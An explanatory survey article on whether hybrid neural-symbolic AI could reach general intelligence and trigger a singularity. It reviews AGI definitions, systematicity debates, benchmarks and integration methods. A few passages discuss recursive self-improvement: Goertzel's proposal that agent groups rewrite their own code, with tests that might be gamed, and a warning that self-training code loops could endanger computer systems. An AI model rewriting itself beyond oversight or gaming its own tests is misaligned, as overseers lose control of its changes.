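# Hybrid neural and symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence and a technological singularity

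## What the claim says, and who holds which part of it

Neurosymbolic AI research builds systems that combine components that learn from data, usually neural networks, with components that manipulate explicit symbols such as logical rules, programs or proofs. Some researchers expect these hybrid systems to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A smaller number also expect a general system to improve AI itself, and the improved systems to be better at making further improvements, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that process sped up enough, the result would be a technological singularity, a point at which progress moves too fast for people to foresee or follow.

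### Learned and symbolic components

A learned component gets its behaviour from fitting data. The usual textbook example is a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. A programmer supplies tens of thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. After training, the network can label a 7 in handwriting that was not among the examples, even though nobody wrote down what a 7 looks like.

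A symbolic component stores explicit statements and derives new ones by fixed operations. A rule engine given the rule "if X is a man, then X is mortal" and the fact "Socrates is a man" substitutes Socrates for X and adds "Socrates is mortal" to its store. The same rule works for any name, and a person can read every step. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984, applied this method to common sense. It now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Its engine can combine the statements that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, and conclude that seeing your child would make you smile.

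Cyc also illustrates a weakness of such systems, which is that a rule with many exceptions, such as "people love their children", leads to confident wrong conclusions. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, add that in almost every application nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge, and that logic works poorly on raw sensory data. Their example is a black-and-white image only 16 pixels square, which can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, a number with 78 digits. No one can list in advance which of them show a cat.

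The digit classifier has the opposite problem. D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, illustrates it with the relation "greater than". Pictures of a 7 and a 3 do not show which number is greater, so a network has to learn the relation from labelled pairs, and success on those pairs does not guarantee success on others. A symbolic system can store the general rule that if one number exceeds a second, and the second exceeds a third, then the first exceeds the third, and can apply it correctly to any numbers. Belle and Marcus list other weaknesses of networks: they need a lot of data, cannot easily take in expert knowledge, are hard for people to inspect, and perform worse when conditions differ from those in training.

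The hope for hybrids rests on dividing the work this way. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, built a system in which a network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber ball is behind the green cube. Mao told Scientific American that a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth. However, the task is narrow, and a person chose the symbols for it in advance.

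### What counts as general intelligence

One popular definition of AGI is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, rejects this as a measure of intelligence because developers can give a system skill at particular tasks with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Such a system might do many jobs but be unable to learn one that its developers had not prepared it for. ARC Prize instead defines AGI as a system that can match "the learning efficiency of humans". The idea comes from François Chollet, who devised the benchmarks. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new task.

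ARC Prize also has a rougher definition, which appears in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. Under it, AGI has arrived once nobody can find a problem that people can solve and AI cannot. One such problem is enough to refute a claim of AGI under this definition, whereas under the economic definition AI can have any number of gaps as long as it can do most paid work.

The choice of AGI definition affects the argument for hybrids. D'Avila Garcez measures AGI by the ability to adapt to novelty from a few examples, which is close to Chollet's view. By that standard, a neural network's need for large amounts of data counts directly against it, whereas by the economic standard it is only an expense. A reader who hears that neural networks "cannot reach AGI" therefore needs to know which definition the speaker is using.

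No test is generally accepted either. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test. In response, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to hold a conversation as a person would. These include the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra had not been tested directly on several other proposed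 dimensions of general intelligence.

The direct results available were strong. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goal in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that gives a model memory, tools and turns) and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to The Decoder, Chollet had argued earlier in the year that a true AGI would solve this benchmark because ordinary people can. But ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score does not prove that a system is AGI.

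The AGI Society also argues that abilities spread over several systems do not show that any one of them is general, a point that matters particularly for hybrids. For example, according to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. The society is not neutral, since its leader, Ben Goertzel, is building a rival kind of system, but its table shows how little the proposed tests have in common.

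### From the intelligence explosion to the singularity

The statistician Irving John Good made the basic argument for a runaway in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also guessed that the hardware would be an artificial neural net, perhaps working very closely with an ordinary computer that would handle the more formalisable operations. This would now be called a hybrid system, but Good mentioned it only in passing, and the argument for an explosion does not depend on it.

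The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this event. John von Neumann had already used it in conversation about accelerating technology in general, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded". Vinge described four possible routes to such intelligence: AI, large computer networks that become intelligent together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought merging people with computers would be easier than building pure AI, and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay also describes how the prediction might fail. Hardware progress would level off if nobody could automate the complex design work behind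 it, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

Ray Kurzweil's version, first set out at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), centers on people merging with AI. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the earlier book's dates. It predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity around 2045, when people will have extended their brains with cloud computing and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. Kurzweil bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2005. Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor and does not predict infinitely fast change.

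Good, Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about what would cause a singularity and what would happen to people. Good's cause is a machine that designs machines. Vinge accepts any superhuman intelligence, and Kurzweil relies on a trend in computing that began long before computers could design anything. People are left behind in Good's account and can no longer predict events in Vinge's, whereas Kurzweil expects them to enhance their own minds fast enough to keep up. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) observe in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that all three accounts require improvement to feed back into the process that produces further improvement.

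That common core helps in judging recent uses of the word. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk had been saying so since January. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported both remarks and noted that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still chose the research goals. A reply to Altman from the University of Sydney holds that the term requires both a machine that repeatedly improves itself and intelligence beyond the human level. This definition is narrower than the one in Vinge's essay, which allows four routes, but it fits the version discussed here. By that standard, Altman and Musk were describing progress toward a singularity that had not yet happened.

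### The five premises

The route from hybrid systems to a singularity depends on five premises:

1. Learned networks alone lack something that general intelligence needs.
2. Symbolic components supply it.
3. The combination is general.
4. A general system can improve the design of AI.
5. Each improvement makes the next at least as easy.

Premises 1 to 3 are about how to build a general system, and premises 4 and 5 are about what happens after it is built. A person can accept the first three without accepting the other two. Human researchers are generally intelligent and have improved AI for decades, but their intelligence did not explode as a result. Machines might do better because they can be copied and run fast, but that argument needs its own evidence about how much progress extra research labour produces.

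The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook. Good said that machines "could design even better machines" and concluded, without arguing for the step, that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But if ideas become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, improvement continues but slows down, however general the machines are.

Premise 4 does not depend on symbolic components or general intelligence either. Axios reports that Anthropic expects its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, and that forecast does not rely on symbolic components. A system might also be excellent at AI research and poor at much else, so self-improvement could begin before anyone had built a general intelligence.

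### Who accepts what

The first premise has wide support among researchers. Scientific American reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, the vast majority said no, and most thought a large amount of symbolic AI was necessary. Two of the field's most decorated researchers object to adding symbolic AI. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argues that methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten those that build in human knowledge, and calls adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has described neurosymbolic approaches as "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, although he also doubts that large language models, the networks behind chatbots,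 will lead to AGI.

Belle and Marcus accept the first premise and most of the second. They consider neurosymbolic AI "likely necessary" for progress, chiefly because reliable answers about the world require an explicit model of it, but "not sufficient on its own", so they in effect reject the third premise. They warn against treating it as a magic bullet for general-purpose AI. Their argument does not lead to a singularity either, and they cite a 2025 newspaper essay by Marcus titled "The Fever Dream of Imminent Superintelligence Is Finally Breaking".

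D'Avila Garcez is more hopeful about the third premise. The subtitle of his paper places neurosymbolic AI on "the road to AGI", and he proposes a cycle of extracting rules from a partly trained network, reasoning with them formally, putting the consolidated knowledge back into a smaller network, and training again. He admits that extraction is the bottleneck and may be impossible for networks as large as current language models. He is wary of self-improvement. He writes that letting a language model run code and then train on the results could endanger computer systems worldwide, and he refers to experiments in which such a loop made performance worse over time.

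Zenil and colleagues' claim concerns premise 4. They hold that a system cannot improve itself open-endedly without symbolic model synthesis, which means building, altering and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal rules. Their reason is that a system cannot learn which changes are improvements just by producing more output. They define symbolic model synthesis by function, so a neural network that really did these things would qualify without a separate symbolic module. This makes their condition weaker than premise 2 may suggest. It is also only a necessary condition, so meeting it would not establish that a system was general or that its improvements would accelerate.

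Goertzel accepts all five premises. He published the book *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2005 and now leads work on Hyperon, a framework that combines many kinds of learning and reasoning. In Shapira's interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he describes language models as a valuable component, something like a knowledge oracle, with the main cognitive loop elsewhere. He places himself between Marcus and those who would simply scale the models up. Like Kurzweil, he expects human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, but he sees no reason why the singularity should take until 2045. He argues that a human-level system could make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its own software, and he expects a massive jump in capability within six to twelve months. The estimate rests on his judgement of how wasteful present software is, and his earlier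 timing was optimistic. Around 2007 he gave talks on reaching human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try", and he now says the world did not try.

He is more careful when he writes about the loop itself. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (Goertzel, 2026) proposes that groups of AI agents add one cognitive mechanism at a time to their own code, test the result against the previous version, and keep what helps. The improved agents should then be better at adding the next mechanism. He calls this a "positive-feedback hypothesis" that remains to be demonstrated. He says it could stall if the agents' coding stays too brittle, the mechanisms fail to reinforce one another, the tests take too many resources or are too easy to game, or people have to keep stepping in.

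## Whether learned networks alone fall short

The first premise is that learned networks lack something general intelligence needs. The standard argument for it comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They pointed out that the abilities to think particular thoughts come in related groups. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and argued that nothing about a neural network guarantees it.

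### Systematicity and variables

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a real speaker of English with someone who has memorised an enormous phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because learning one entry teaches nothing about the others. Real speakers do not have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that speakers build sentences from reusable parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" can stand between any two noun phrases, then a grammar that allows "John loves the girl" must also allow "the girl loves John". They held that thoughts are systematic in the same way, so thoughts must also have parts that the mind can rearrange.

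Some network designs of the time had no such parts. One proposal represented John's love for the girl with three features: John as the one who loves, loving itself, and the girl as the one loved. The thought that the girl loves John needs two different features, for John as the one loved and the girl as the one who loves. Nothing in the design connects the two features for John, so training could give the network one thought without the other. Training could also give it both, but the design would not explain why people always have both.

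Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. They would then describe the network as the hardware and the symbolic system as the mind. Their argument therefore allows that a network could think systematically, but implies that one which does so dependably must be handling symbols at some level of description. A trained network could do this without anyone adding a separate symbolic component.

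The psychologist Gary Marcus made the complaint more specific in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argued that minds use variables, placeholders that can take any value, and that common kinds of network do not. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, the network returns 1110. People who see the same examples usually conclude that the task is to copy any number, and answer 1111. Both answers fit the training data, but only the person's answer treats the last digit as another value of the same variable. The network fails because its training adjusts the connections to each output digit separately, so what it learns about copying the first three digits does not carry over to the fourth.

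### Learning a new verb

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2017) turned the argument into an experiment on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. They built a small artificial language called SCAN, in which a network has to translate commands into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with only one correct translation. They trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for translation.

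When a random fifth of the commands was held back for testing, the best network translated 99.8% of them into the correct action sequences. Even when trained on only 4% of the commands, it translated about 93% of the rest correctly. In a second test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In a third test, the networks had to produce longer action sequences than any in training, and the best score was 20.8%.

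The networks scored about 90% on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump". The left-turn action also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in many contexts during training, whereas the jump action appeared in only one. Even then, the networks seemed to have memorized phrases rather than learned how to combine them. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

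Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks generalise strongly but do not extract rules. They noted that a network trained on "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that the word behaves like "walk", so they added some commands combining "jump" with other words to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38% with eight examples, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. A system that had found the rule would not improve this gradually. Still, the result suggests that the networks could learn the task but needed more examples than a person would.

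*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned the test itself, arguing that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. It also cited an experiment on a related task in which a few of many networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned to combine functions correctly. This suggests that the architecture allowed the compositional solution but ordinary training rarely produced it.

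Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead of the network. They used a small standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, with no added symbolic machinery. They trained it by meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each of the 100,000 training problems had its own randomly generated grammar, so memorising word meanings was useless. The network had to work out new translations from a few examples. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network a grammar it had never seen.

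Researchers gave the same task to 25 people and a neural network. Participants had to learn made-up words from 14 examples, including "dax", which stood for a red circle, and "fep", which meant "repeat the previous item three times". They then translated ten new instructions. People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. These figures are close partly because the researchers had mixed typical human mistakes into the network's target answers at roughly the human rate. It is more telling that the most systematic version of the network got every instruction right when it gave its single most probable answer.

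A version of this method also solved the "jump" problem in SCAN, cutting the error rate from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22% with the same type of network. This result is direct evidence against the view that a standard network cannot generalise systematically. But the method failed on all of SCAN's longer sequences, and on every example of three new kinds of sentence structure in another benchmark. According to Lake and Baroni, meta-learning works when a new problem resembles the training problems, even if the particular words and combinations are new. A network trained this way will not automatically handle a kind of generalisation it has not practised. The training data came from a program that generated grammars and applied their rules, so people had supplied symbolic structure through the data even though the network contained none.

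### Long puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which extended the debate to reasoning models, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tested these models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

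The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. This looked like strong evidence for the first premise, since symbolic components execute known procedures well.

The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found serious faults in the design. The graders required a complete list of moves, which for large puzzles could exceed the model's output limit. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the graders marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one.

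These objections weaken the claim of a general collapse in reasoning, but they do not explain every failure. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple tested, could solve the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, well within any length limit. Apple's researchers suggested that the river-crossing puzzle was rarer in the training data. If so, the models' skill depended on a puzzle's familiarity as well as its difficulty, the same weakness that SCAN exposed.

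### The case for scale

Because of the history of AI, Richard Sutton thinks adding hand-crafted symbols to networks is probably a mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes a pattern that he says has repeated for 70 years. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes theirs. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

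His explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while building in human knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it less able to use the extra power. He recommends building in only methods that let a system discover things for itself, and he names two, learning and search.

Search makes this essay harder to use as an argument against hybrids. A chess program that searches for moves is a symbolic component, because it manipulates explicit positions according to the rules of the game. The history Sutton describes is evidence against writing down what experts know, as the Cyc project did with common sense. It is much weaker evidence against a symbolic component that uses more computing power to get better answers.

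Many people took the essay as support for ever larger language models. Sutton disagreed in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), arguing that these models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning what happens when they act. He said they have no goal in the world, and so cannot tell from experience whether an answer was right. Patel replied that language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and could detect a mistaken approach halfway through a problem. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning because its rules are given, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves.

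By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they improved enormously with more computing power but depend on a finite stock of human writing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he praised them as a breakthrough in an area that "was always a holdout for symbolic methods", and estimated that fluent use of language makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He thinks they lack the ability to keep learning during use. A language model can use new information in a conversation, but its weights stay fixed. Updating them after every new example tends to destroy what the network has already learned. Sutton and his former student Javed propose to prevent this by letting each weight change at its own learned rate and by regularly adding new units with random weights. They have founded a company on the idea, so they stand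 to gain if the current approach has reached its limits.

Sutton therefore agrees with Marcus that today's language models lack something important, but he thinks the remedy is a better learning algorithm and that the network should find its own abstractions. One can accept the first premise for current models without accepting the second, that symbolic components supply what is missing.

### Opinion in 2025 and evidence from 2026

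The evidence that AI researchers support the first premise comes largely from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, in a panel report on the future of the field. The survey had 475 respondents, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Because the question was about scaling, a respondent could expect that to fail and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed, as Sutton does. The survey also predates every model released in 2026, so respondents had not yet seen how much further the methods would go.

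A more recent benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no access to tools such as search or code execution. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in each family share the same underlying task but differ in names, order or visual details.

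The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a family of four questions, with four tries per question. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Nearly every model could solve at least one question in every family.

Requiring 16 correct answers in a row lowers scores even when mistakes are rare, so a drop was inevitable. How the mistakes are distributed matters more. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, and the other half from questions it got wrong every time. Allowing the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, four tries instead of one raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its failures were consistent.

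Yet when a model failed a question, it usually solved the other three in the family. Kelly and colleagues infer that the models mostly have the underlying ability but apply it inconsistently. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably have concluded that the models lack reusable parts, because they argued that a mind with such parts would not succeed at one version of a task and fail at a close variant. The data cannot fully settle the matter, because most of the errors were visual, and a change that preserves the logic of a question can still make a picture harder to read, for instance by hiding part of an object. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that something in that picture was difficult.

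The pattern of errors fits poorly with the argument that networks need symbols. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly from misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score was 98.3% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, which include manipulating symbols strictly by rule, and 90.2% on vision. Humans, by contrast, were most accurate on vision and had some of their worst results on mathematics and algorithms, though on a larger set of candidate questions. The models of 2026 are thus strongest where the classic argument predicted weakness, and their main remaining weakness is in perception, where Belle and Marcus themselves point out that logic works poorly.

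The models' strength in symbol manipulation depends on extra reasoning before they answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and algorithmic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Networks apparently follow rules much more dependably when they can work through the steps, but the extra reasoning does little to correct a misread image.

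Some older types of error also persist. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, such as an altered condition in a well-known riddle. Models also made 132 errors while carrying out simple text procedures. The smallest models made 111 of these, and in 42 of the 132 the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer.

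Humanity's First Exam includes only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so it concentrates on weak spots and doesn't represent ordinary use. It also doesn't show that people would be more consistent, because nobody tested them on repeated tries or on the variants. Four people each tried one question per family, and on the final set they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. If a person's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

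People are clearly better at some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models from earlier that year on 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or connected regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The gap is far too large to be explained by occasional lapses, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

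### Impossible, expensive or unreliable

Lake and Baroni's second study produced systematic generalisation in an ordinary transformer, so the claim that networks cannot achieve it in principle has failed. Fodor and Pylyshyn never quite made that claim, since they allowed that a network could implement a symbolic system. The more modest claim that nothing in the design of a standard network guarantees systematic behaviour still stands. Training has to produce it, and may do so only for some kinds of problem.

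The claim that networks *need more data* than people has held up better. Lake and Baroni's transformer learned new words from 14 examples, as people did, but only after practising on 100,000 other problems. The comparison isn't straightforward, because the adults had also had many years of practice with language. Needing more data counts heavily against a network only if AGI means efficient learning.

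The claim that networks are *unreliable* fits the 2026 evidence best, but they are becoming more reliable. On Humanity's First Exam, the consistency score of Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, and that of OpenAI's Astra rose from 83.4% in GPT-6 to 92.4% in GPT-6.2. No one has shown that networks can't become as reliable as humans.

The unreliability of learned networks is also a more practical reason to build hybrids than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn offered. A short conventional program can reverse a list or sort names correctly every time, with very little computation, once the request has been converted into a form it can use. A network that gets such tasks right 98% of the time may still be worth connecting to that program, particularly in a long chain of steps where one mistake spoils the result.

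## How learned and symbolic components are joined

A neural network produces continuous values, such as a 70% chance that an image shows a 3, while a logical rule works on definite statements, such as "this image shows a 3". Every hybrid system needs a way to connect the two. The method used largely determines what the system can learn, how large a problem it can handle and how it fails.

### Kautz's six types

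The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a widely used classification of hybrids in a 2020 lecture. Its six types run roughly from loose to tight integration, and both *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) summarise it:

1. Ordinary deep learning on symbols, where words go into a network and words come out.
2. A symbolic program that calls a network. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, searches through possible moves and uses a network to judge the positions.
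3. A network and a symbolic component side by side, as when a network recognises the objects in a picture and a program answers questions about them.
4. A network whose training regime follows symbolic rules.
5. A network with rules built into its structure or its training objective.
6. A network with a symbolic reasoning engine inside it. Kautz thought this design had the most potential but said that nobody had fully achieved it.

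Other researchers have since classified these systems differently, and *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that the field has no generally accepted definition of its subject. Kautz's loosest type includes every chatbot, so a reader learns little from the word "hybrid" without knowing how the parts connect. Three ways of connecting them show most of the range: building logic into training, having a language model write logic for a solver, and running a logical planner on top of learned perception.

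### Logic inside training

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends a logic programming language so that a neural network can supply some of its facts. Its main example, now a standard test, is adding handwritten digits. The training data consist of pairs of images with the correct sum, without labels for the individual digits. The program contains one rule: the sum is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and X + Y = Z. For each image, the network supplies the probability of each of the ten digits.

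Suppose the network reads image 1 as a 3 with probability 0.7 or an 8 with probability 0.3, and image 2 as a 5 (0.6) or a 6 (0.4). There are four combinations:

| Reading | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 3 and 6 | 9 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| 8 and 5 | 13 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| 8 and 6 | 14 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

If the correct sum is 8, the system gave the right answer a probability of 0.42. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or about 0.87. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

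Only one of the four combinations adds up to 8, so the loss falls when the network gives more probability to 3 for the first image and to 5 for the second. The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, so the training procedure can work backwards through it to find how much each output contributed. For image 1, it raises the network's internal score for 3 in proportion to the 0.3 probability not yet given to 3, and lowers the score for 8 by the same amount. It would make the same correction if a person had labelled the image as a 3. If the two probabilities then rise to 0.8 and 0.7, the probability of the sum 8 becomes 0.56 and the loss drops to 0.58.

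Several pairs of digits often fit the same sum. If the network also gave some probability to 4 for both images, then 4 + 4 would count towards the sum 8 as well, and training would reinforce both pairs in proportion to their probabilities. The network has to learn which pair is right from other training examples. This works well for digit addition. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a system trained only on sums, identifies about 97% of individual digits correctly.

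The rule also works on new problems. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on single digits, then had it add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program. The ordinary network they compared it with chose among the 19 possible sums of two digits, so it could not give a larger answer.

Logic Tensor Networks, another well-known design, use fuzzy logic instead of probability. A value of 0.7 for "image 1 shows a 3" means that the statement is true to degree 0.7, as "this man is tall" might be, not that it has a 70% chance of being true. A common version computes "and" by multiplying the two statements' values, and "or" by adding the values and subtracting their product. Training then maximises the degree to which the examples satisfy the rules.

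In the digit example, "image 1 shows a 3 and image 2 shows a 5" has a probability and a fuzzy value of 0.42. For "image 1 shows a 3 or an 8", the probability is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, since the network gave no other digit any probability. The fuzzy value is only 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.79, because the formula ignores the fact that an image can't show both. Even repeating a statement changes its fuzzy value, since "a 3 and a 3" comes to 0.49. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that logically equivalent rules can therefore train a network differently, and that the highest fuzzy score may not match any definite set of true and false statements. Fuzzy methods can avoid adding up every possible combination, but they are more likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

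The semantic loss goes back to probability but uses the rules only as a penalty during training. Van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, gives the example of a network that classifies a traffic light as both red and green. If the network assigns independent probabilities of 0.9 to red and 0.3 to green, the probability of both is 0.27. The probability of satisfying the rule "not both" is therefore 0.73, and the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Reducing the penalty pushes green down three times as strongly as red, because red has three times the probability. This would happen even if the light were actually green, so the rule makes the outputs consistent but not necessarily correct.

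After training, developers can discard the rules and run the network alone, which is fast. But nothing then guarantees that the network's output follows the rules, and Belle and Marcus list this among the field's open problems. DeepProbLog still applies its rules after training and gives zero probability to any answer that breaks them.

### A language model that writes the logic

The digit program needs a person to write its rule. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to do this instead. In one of its problems, roughly paraphrased, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a show if and only if she binge-watches it. She has not downloaded the Netflix show *Black Mirror*. The task is to determine whether *Black Mirror* is popular.

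The language model first translates each sentence into a formula, choosing its own predicates, such as Popular(x) and Download(x, y). A conventional theorem prover then reasons from the formulas. If it rejects a formula as ungrammatical, the language model gets the error message and tries again. In one example, Karen would binge-watch the show if it were popular, and would therefore download it. She has not downloaded it, so the prover concludes that it is not popular. A last step turns the result back into an ordinary answer.

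The solver helped most where the reasoning was long. Its advantage over letting the model reason step by step in words grew from 7% on problems that needed no deduction to 39% on those that needed the longest deductions. With GPT-4, accuracy on logic questions from the US law school admission test rose from 35% to 43%. But accuracy fell from 99% to 83% on one artificial set of simple deductions. GPT-4 could already do those in words, so translating them for the solver mostly added a chance to make mistakes.

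Translation was the weak step. Only 33% of GPT-4's formulas for the law school questions ran, and for the others the system fell back on the model's own reasoning. Of the formulas that ran, 60% led to the right answer. Letting the model revise its formulas raised the share that ran to 40%, but their accuracy slipped to 59%. Error messages can help the model correct a formula's grammar but not its meaning. In one case GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote that Dan ranked higher than Eve. The solver accepted this because it cannot check whether a correctly written premise is true.

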